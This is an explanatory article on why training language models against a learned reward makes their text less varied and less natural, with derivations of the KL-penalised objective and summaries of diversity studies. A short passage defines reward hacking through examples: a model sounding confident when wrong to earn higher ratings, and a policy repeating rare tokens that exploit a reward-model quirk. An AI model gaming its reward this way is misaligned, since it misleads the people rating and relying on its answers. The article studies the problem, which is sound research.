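# Why training on a learned reward makes language models' text narrow and unnatural, and how this relates to reward hacking

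## How a language model is trained on a learned reward

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. In the longest stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, most of it from the web. They then train it to answer requests in several shorter stages, together called post-training. In one of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to raise the score that a second model gives its answers. The second model learned to score answers from people's choices between them.

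People usually prefer a model's answers after it has been trained on a learned reward. But the answers also tend to become more similar across samples and to use more stock phrases and set formats that few people would use themselves. Researchers disagree about the cause, and about whether this narrowing is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model's score rises but the quality the score is meant to measure does not.

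### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' answers to the request "Write me a short poem about a goldfish". A poem is a good test case because no program can check whether it is good. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists poetry writing and summarisation as tasks for which developers commonly learn the reward from people.

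A pretrained model continues the text it is given. Given the goldfish request, it might write a poem, or it might add a second request, a forum reply or the footer of a web page, since all of these follow such sentences online. Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

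The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers, given the prompt. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts in this stage for InstructGPT, which set the pattern for ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Data sets have grown since then, and other models now write many of the examples. Lambert puts the number of SFT examples for Tülu 3 at about a million, most of them synthetic. After this stage, the model answers the goldfish request with a poem. A frozen copy of the model usually serves as the reference model, which is used in later training to measure how far the model has moved.

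Next, the SFT model writes several goldfish poems and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time across all kinds of requests, though agreement on poems may be lower. The basic recipe keeps only which answer the labeller preferred in each pair, not why or by how much.

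From these pairs developers fit a reward model. They usually start from a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and train it on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two poems, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the chance that a person prefers the first poem. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and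 a loser $y_l$.

Reward models often mispredict labellers' choices. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by a held-out group. At least some of this error arises because the labellers often disagreed with one another.

During reward training, the model, now called the policy, receives the goldfish prompt and writes a poem. The reward model gives the poem a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring poems more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage and no new human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced the labellers' judgments. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model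 to GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time.

### The objective

Written out, reward training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy writes to prompts $x$ drawn from the collection $D$. The second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers the policy writes, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain goldfish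 poem, that poem counts as $\ln 10$, about 2.3, in the average each time the policy writes it.

The coefficient β converts this distance into reward points. At β = 0.1, a poem that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points, so training favors the change only if the poem scores correspondingly better than the alternatives. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model, meaning training past the point where higher scores still go with better answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves the variety of answers, so that the policy does not collapse onto a single high-scoring one. The second reason would apply even if every score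 were correct, because a policy could in principle still produce the same high-scoring poem over and over.

### Training without a reward model, or without human taste

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same comparisons and the same penalised objective but skips the separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

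This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. In effect, the policy is its own reward model, and an answer's implicit reward is how much more probable it has become since training began. In the standard form, the policy is trained on a fixed set of winning and losing poems, without generating new ones. The reward is still learned, because it comes from the same human choices.

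Verifiable rewards don't depend on human taste. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. According to Lambert, the reward in such domains is less prone to overoptimisation, and many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty to let the policy explore further. The goldfish poem has no comparable check, because a program can count its lines but can't tell whether they are worth reading.

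Current models are usually trained with a mixture of methods. The final stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. In some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then distil the specialists into one final model. It is therefore risky to attribute a finished model's habits to any one stage. Experiments that compare a model before and after a single stage provide clearer evidence.

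### Diversity loss, naturalness and reward hacking

Diversity loss is a fall in how much a model's answers differ from one another, in wording (lexical diversity) or in meaning (semantic diversity). Severe cases are called mode collapse. In an experiment in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated descriptions of random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. More than one in ten were named "Astrid". Any one of those answers is fine by itself, because diversity is a property of a set of answers.

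Naturalness is how closely text resembles what people write in the same setting. Lambert lists "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the common phrases of early chat models, and few people would begin a poem for a friend with either. Unnatural text isn't necessarily bad. For example, someone who asks how to sleep better may well prefer headings and bullet points to the paragraph a friend would write.

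Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that sounds confident when it is wrong, which can lead people to rate it higher. In Lambert's cruder example, a policy repeats rare tokens that happen to increase the score through a quirk of the reward model. Establishing that reward hacking has occurred requires both the score and an independent measure of quality, since the text alone does not show how the score changed.

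By these definitions, each problem can occur without the others. A policy could write the same charming, human-sounding goldfish poem every time, or confidently give a different false answer to every question. A policy that writes only rhyming poems because the labellers like rhyme is harder to classify. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whether the reward was meant to represent only the labellers' preferences or those of a wider group that includes readers who prefer free verse.

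### Matching a spread and maximising a score

Pretraining and SFT both train a model by imitation. Unlike reward training, imitation uses a loss that measures how closely the model matches the whole distribution of texts in the training data. Suppose 60% of the goldfish poems in a training set rhyme, 30% are free verse and 10% are haiku. The imitation loss is lowest when the model writes goldfish poems in those proportions. If the model almost never writes haiku, its loss is high on each one in the data, and if it gives them zero probability, its loss is infinite.

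Suppose next that a reward model gives every rhyming poem 2.0 points, free verse 1.8 and haiku 1.5. A policy that keeps the original proportions earns 1.89 on average, while one that writes only rhyming poems earns 2.0. If all three kinds scored 2.0, every mixture would earn the same, and so would a policy that wrote only one kind. The reward model scores each poem separately from the others that the policy writes for the same prompt, so a poem's score doesn't change when the policy stops writing haiku. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as the difference between a generative model, which is supposed to capture a varied distribution, and a policy in the usual reinforcement learning sense, which is supposed to choose the best action.

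In the penalised objective, the reward term depends only on the policy's average score. Only the KL term depends on how the policy otherwise spreads its probability across responses. That term compares the policy with the reference model, not with human writing, so if SFT has already made the goldfish poems uniform, the penalty preserves the uniformity.

The source of the samples also matters. SFT trains on a fixed set, so the model keeps seeing the haiku in it. Reward training uses the policy's own output, so as the policy writes fewer haiku, fewer are scored. Lambert calls SFT mode-covering and reward training mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of probable answers. But he also recounts experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier skills better than SFT did, the reverse of what these names suggest. Although those experiments concerned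 the forgetting of tasks, not variety among answers to one prompt, they are a reason not to predict the outcome of training from the form of the loss.

The usual evaluations do not detect the problem either. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a model can score well on accuracy or win rate (how often judges prefer its answer to another model's) while giving the same good answer every time.

Five explanations of the narrowing are in play, and each puts the cause at a different point in this process:

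- The objective itself favours concentration on the highest-scoring answers, even if every score is right.
- Raters prefer familiar text and the taste of the majority, and the reward model passes these preferences on.
- The reward model makes errors, giving certain phrases and formats more credit than people would, and training multiplies whatever it over-credits.
- Earlier fine-tuning on a narrow set of example answers does most of the damage before reward training begins.
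- Much of the variety that disappears was bad text, such as off-topic or broken answers, which the training was meant to remove.

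## How diversity and naturalness are measured, and how much is lost

Researchers measure variety in wording separately from variety in meaning, because two answers can say the same thing with almost no words in common, or contradict each other while using nearly all the same words. Naturalness needs its own measures, since even a very varied set of answers may be unlike anything people write.

### Four lines about a goldfish

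Suppose a policy receives the goldfish request four times and its poems open like this:

- The goldfish circles its bowl.
- A small fish swims round.
- Round the tank goes Goldie.
- My pet loops behind glass.

Each line uses different words to describe a pet fish circling in a container. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures that would give this set quite different scores.

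Distinct n-grams measure wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, here treated as words. The four lines contain 20 words, 18 of them different ("the" and "round" each occur twice), so the share of distinct words is 0.90. All 16 two-word runs are different, which makes that share 1. But the raw share falls as text gets longer, because any writer starts to reuse words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length by dividing the number of distinct items by the number that random draws would produce:

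$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $N$ is the number of distinct items, $C$ the total number and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 20 random draws give about 19.8 different words, while 2,000 draws give only about 865. The raw share drops from 0.99 to 0.43 although the source is the same, while EAD stays at 1. The four goldfish lines score 18/19.8, or 0.91, for single words, so by this measure they are nearly as varied as text can be. Kirk and colleagues average EAD over runs of one to five tokens.

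A sentence embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, meant to capture a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Kirk and colleagues compute embeddings with a model called Sentence-BERT, and their SBERT score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers. If all six pairs in a set of four answers had a cosine of 0.8 (an invented figure), the set would score only 0.2.

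The third measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The NLI score rises with contradictions and falls with implications. The pair "The goldfish circles its bowl" and "A small fish swims round" would score low, because the first more or less implies the second. "The goldfish is happy" and "The goldfish is dead" would score high, though they share three of their four words. However, a poem about a goldfish's colour neither implies nor contradicts one about its death, so changing the subject does little to raise the score.

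None of these scores indicates how many different answers a set contains. The Vendi score does, by converting similarities into an effective number. For $n$ answers, write the similarities in an $n \times n$ table with ones on the diagonal, divide every entry by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction and which add up to 1. Then

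$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Four identical answers score 1 and four completely dissimilar ones score 4. If all six pairwise cosine similarities are 0.8, one eigenvalue is 0.85, the other three are 0.05, and the score is 1.8, so the four goldfish lines count as fewer than two different poems. The score is reliable only if the similarities are measured well.

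Researchers disagree about how well such measures match human judgement, partly because they read the same evidence differently. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant as showing that all three measures they use agree well with people's ratings of diversity. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, cite the same study as showing that existing metrics often correlate poorly with people's judgements of content. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, give a fuller account. In that study, Sentence-BERT was the best automatic measure of varied content but still did worse than human raters, and every neural measure got worse on examples where the form did not vary.

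### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk and colleagues apply each measure in two ways. If $D$ is a diversity measure and $O_i$ is the set of answers to prompt $i$, then

$$\text{per-prompt diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{cross-prompt diversity} = D\big(\{\text{first answer in each } O_i\}\big)$$

The study used 500 prompts and 16 answers to each. A policy that always wrote the same poem about a given animal would have no per-prompt diversity, but its cross-prompt diversity might look normal because its poems about a goldfish, a heron and a badger would still differ. If it also began every poem with the same phrase, its cross-prompt diversity would fall too. Most stock phrases and set formats recur across prompts in this way. A measure taken on one prompt at a time can't distinguish a habit specific to that prompt from one that appears everywhere.

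### Three ways to judge naturalness

The easiest test to run is likelihood under the reference model. The average log-probability per token measures how expected a text is, and it is often reported as perplexity, the exponential of the negative of that average. But likely text doesn't necessarily read like human writing. People use unexpected words, while a repeated phrase often becomes more probable with each repetition, so a looping answer can score higher than a person's. The result also depends on the reference model. If SFT has already made "Certainly!" a common opening, the SFT model will give it a high likelihood.

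Likelihood is also a weak guide to which answers people like when their tastes differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and compared the ratings with the answers' perplexity under 56 language models. The correlation was lower than in the full set both among answers of similar quality and among answers on which the raters disagreed.

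A more direct test is to train a classifier on samples of human and model writing, then have it estimate which of the two a new text resembles. The classifier can use any difference between the samples, including length or formatting that readers would not mind, and new models may write differently from those in its training data. Asking a general-purpose language model to judge the text may not work either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites research by Shaib and colleagues in which language models could not reliably detect "slop", an informal word for the stock material common in model text.

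Human judgement is the closest measure of naturalness, but it is slow, and readers usually see only one or two texts. Someone who reads a single story about a woman called Elara has no reason to object to the name. Collecting human writing for comparison has also become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer three prompts, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left them out of their results.

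### What changed between SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made the founding comparison of diversity before and after reward training. They trained LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. The reward training used PPO with β = 0.05. They repeated the summarisation experiments with OPT, an older family of Meta models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. For a second task, following general instructions, they used existing SFT and RLHF models from the AlpacaFarm research project.

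They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Best-of-16 and RLHF both rely on a reward model, so any difference between them must come from how the training used the reward.

On summarisation with LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced per-prompt diversity by EAD and SBERT. The NLI score showed no meaningful difference. Cross-prompt diversity fell only slightly. For OPT, Kirk and colleagues give exact figures, and here all three per-prompt scores fell sharply:

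| OPT size | Measure | Per prompt: SFT | Per prompt: RLHF | Across prompts: SFT | Across prompts: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | EAD | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 125M | SBERT | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 125M | NLI | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6.7B | EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B | SBERT | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6.7B | NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen copies of one summary would have an EAD of about one sixteenth, or 0.06, so the largest OPT model, which scored 0.07, must have written nearly the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts, however, varied as much as the SFT model's. The smallest OPT model lost variety both among summaries of the same post and across posts.

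With LLaMA, best-of-16 outputs were as diverse across prompts as SFT outputs, or more so, by EAD and SBERT. Kirk and colleagues infer that using the reward model cannot by itself explain the loss of diversity across prompts. This is some evidence against blaming the reward model's errors alone, though picking the best of 16 answers probably exploits such errors much less than a full PPO run does.

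The RLHF models produced less varied text but handled unfamiliar inputs better than the SFT models. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answer with a reference answer. On summarisation, best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. All three did worse on the news articles by a similar amount, so RLHF beat SFT there mainly because it was already better on the Reddit posts. On instruction following, RLHF came first, and its advantage on new inputs was clearest for requests that combined several steps. Kirk and colleagues call this a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, and suspect that it is partly unavoidable and partly due to the methods of the time.

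The evidence for the generalisation side of that trade-off relies heavily on GPT-4 as a judge. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the labellers showed no preference for RLHF over SFT on this unfamiliar material.

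Kirk and colleagues then tried to recover the lost variety with the KL penalty, training LLaMA on summarisation with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Per-prompt diversity fell as β rose, and the summaries generally got worse. This doesn't follow from the objective, since a larger β should hold the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, and as β grows without limit the best possible policy becomes the SFT model. The cause is more likely something about the training runs, such as how PPO behaved under a heavy penalty. Kirk and colleagues do not identify it, and the sweep covered one model on one task.

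Their main result has a similar limit, because it comes only from summarisation. In early tests on instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the measures were unsuitable, because they work best on short texts, while instruction answers are longer and RLHF makes them longer still. Good summaries of the same text ought to resemble one another, so some of the variety lost in summarisation may have been bad summaries. This is why some later researchers count diversity only among good answers. Others have since measured diversity in Olmo 3, a more recent open model, after each stage of its training.

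### How finished models compare with people and each other

NoveltyBench, *Artificial Hivemind* and the character-name study all test finished models. They can show that current models' text is narrow, but not how much of the narrowness reward training caused, because none of them compares the same model before and after that training.

Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench from 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They wrote 100 of these themselves and took the rest from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each prompt ten times. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count as different. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them, which matched human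 labels on 79 of 100 further pairs.

GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Smaller models usually gave more varied answers. In Google's open Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. Eight of the paper's authors also answered the 100 curated prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. Because the eight were all at one university, their answers probably varied less than the general public's would, so Zhang and colleagues treat their score as a rough lower bound for people. All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025.

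A second NoveltyBench score takes quality into account. It gives each new kind of answer a quality rating from 1 to 10, gives repeats zero, and weights later answers less because a user may have stopped reading:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{q_1 + p\,q_2 + p^2 q_3 + \dots + p^9 q_{10}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^9}$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_{10}$ are the ratings of the ten answers in order, with repeats rated zero, and $p$, set to 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 2.36. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81, so many of them were evidently poor. The ratings come from a reward model, so any error that reward models share would also affect the utility.

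Jiang and colleagues compared 25 models on 100 open-ended questions from real users, collecting 50 answers per question from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a single model's answers to a question exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 for each pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

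Jiang and colleagues put the cosine of randomly paired answers between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8, but they present that figure only as a guide to the scale. Those pairs answer different questions, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in answers from 43 of the original study's models. They picked pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median cosine of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. At 0.7, four poems with four separate ideas would have a Vendi score of about 2.2, hardly more than that of the four goldfish lines.

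Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8, depending on how they sorted the ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of same-question pairs did, which is two to three times as many. The models do seem to repeat ideas, though less than the original comparison suggests. Newer models don't clearly do better. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics and found an average cosine similarity of 0.805 within each model. When the topic was time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers to the same prompt, so we don't know how much more often models make this comparison than people do.

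Embedding measures can also exaggerate an improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, an embedding measure similar to the Vendi score, rose by two thirds within models, from 17.4 to 28.9, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

Names are easier to count. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages, under eight ways of choosing the characters' names. They measured the chance that two characters drawn at random have the same name:

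$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of characters. When the models named characters as they liked, the average was 7.3%, about what 14 equally common names would give. On average more than a fifth of a model's characters had its favourite name. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five commonest names in all four languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French registry.

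To test naturalness, Mozo Quesada and colleagues checked whether each first name appeared in a civil registry. When they banned each model's 20 most frequent names, repetition fell to about 1.6%, but the share of registered names dropped from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German ones. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, began naming characters Hemlock. The ban would count as a success if only diversity were measured, even though it made the names less natural.

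Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method has the model propose several sets of names, then favours sets whose names it has seldom used before. In its strictest form, this cut repetition to 0.4% and kept the English share of registered names at 44%. Three readers, who did not know which method had produced which story, compared the names with those in ordinary model stories. A majority preferred the new names in six of the eight comparisons that were not ties, but eight comparisons are too few to establish a difference. The researchers also note that the strict version repeats names less often than human fiction does, since real people often share a name and novelists reuse common ones.

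## The view that the objective narrows the text even with a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward training without a KL penalty would push the model towards a single answer even if the reward model made no errors. In the earlier goldfish example, even if every poem got exactly the score its readers would want, any probability left on lower-scoring poems would reduce the average reward.

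This problem is separate from reward hacking and from a failure to try enough different answers, because training that sampled every possible poem and scored each one perfectly would have the same optimum.

Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output. They argue that a probability distribution over outputs is still useful, because it can show how uncertain the model is and because drawing many samples and comparing them often works better than taking the single most probable output.

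### The target distribution

The KL penalty changes the optimum. For one prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y) - \beta\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. Taking $-\beta$ outside the brackets and combining the reward with the reference probability gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y) - \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\big)\Big]$$

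The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$G(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,G) + \beta\log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $G$, the target distribution. DPO has the same target because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from this formula.

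With the goldfish scores used earlier (2.0 for rhyming poems, 1.8 for free verse and 1.5 for haiku), the target distribution depends on β as follows:

| | Rhyming | Free verse | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Target, β = 1 | 66.2% | 27.1% | 6.7% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 93.6% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Target, β = 0.05 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0007% |

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief about what text to write, the reward is new evidence, and the target is the updated belief. In this interpretation, the penalty prevents collapse, which is why RLHF can preserve the fluency and variety of the original model.

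GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that with the settings developers often use, the target has little variety, so a perfectly successful training run would end in collapse. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how large β is in practice compared with the gaps between scores.

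### How small score gaps become large probability gaps

The total $Z$ cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves

$$\log\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two poems, and one scores 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target distribution makes the higher-scoring poem $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other.

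Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the first poem 52.5% of the time. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other, so the target of the penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. That power is 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1. In the goldfish example, people prefer a rhyming poem to free verse 55% of the time. The reference model writes two rhyming poems for each one in free verse, but at β = 0.1 the target has about fifteen. Training can therefore turn a slight preference into an almost exclusive habit even when the reward model measures that preference accurately.

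The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten. A β of 0.001 is therefore not comparable between a study whose learned rewards range over several points and one whose rewards are all 0 or 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a small artificial problem with 100 possible outputs, in which two groups of outputs had high rewards. Each output in the first group had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference distribution. Each output in the second had a reward of 1.0 but a log-probability of about −5.95, which made it nearly seven times rarer. The two should be equally likely when the reward gap, 0.25, equals β times the gap in log-probability, 1.9, which gives β ≈ 0.132. In their runs, the preference switched from the more common output to the higher-reward one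 between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Both outputs stay reasonably likely only within a fairly narrow range of β. By the formula, the less likely of the two has at least a quarter of their combined probability only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. At β = 0.01, the better output is about ten billion times as likely as the other. With more than two good answers, usually no single β balances them all, because each pair balances at a different β.

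Researchers have also tried reversing the KL penalty, so that it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything the reference model writes, so it has a reputation for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its target has a different form:

$$G_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

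where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the penalty. That is roughly right for the most common kind of poem. At β = 0.1 the reversed penalty would still make 87% of the goldfish poems rhyme. But it treats rare kinds much more gently, leaving haiku at 1.8%, about 17 times their share under the standard penalty. At β = 0.001 it would leave free verse at 0.15%, while the standard penalty would leave practically none.

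### The objection that every answer stays possible

The target gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could write, whatever β is, because $e^{R/\beta}$ is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training models that score reasoning steps, presents this as a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimum does too, so the trained model cannot collapse onto one or a few actions.

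The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a non-zero probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.05, someone would have to request about 130,000 goldfish poems to expect one haiku. A poem with odds of one in $10^{43}$ would in practice never appear.

The penalty also does very little to discourage dropping whole categories. At β = 0.1, the reference mixture of goldfish poems scores 1.890 on the penalised objective, and the target scores 1.956, the maximum. A policy that wrote only rhyming poems, but kept the reference model's variety among them, would score 1.949. Keeping free verse and haiku therefore raises the maximum score by only 0.007 points.

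The objection is much stronger against a single exact text. If each token of a 40-token poem has a probability of one in four under the reference model, a policy that always wrote that poem would have a KL divergence of about 55 from the reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty would be 5.5 reward points, far more than most poems could gain over their competitors, so the optimal policy would spread its probability over many wordings. At β = 0.001 the penalty would be only 0.055 points. With a moderate β, the theory therefore predicts that the policy will lose kinds of poem more readily than it will repeat one poem word for word.

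One result described earlier doesn't fit the formula: Kirk and colleagues' summaries became less varied as β rose.

### When good answers score the same

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward term in their log-ratio is zero and only the reference ratio remains. An answer that was 15 times as common as another before training is still 15 times as common in the target, whatever the value of β. Such ties are usual with verifiable rewards, because all correct answers get the same reward. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make a rare correct answer more common relative to the other correct ones.

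GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because they call a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Kirk and colleagues asked the more common question of whether training reduces the variety that was there before. By that standard, the correct answers lose no variety when their rewards are equal. The target explains why training doesn't make rare correct answers more common, but not why they would become rarer.

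An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy directly for spreading its probability, would change the ratio. If $\eta$ is the weight of the bonus, the target becomes

$$G(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{R(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

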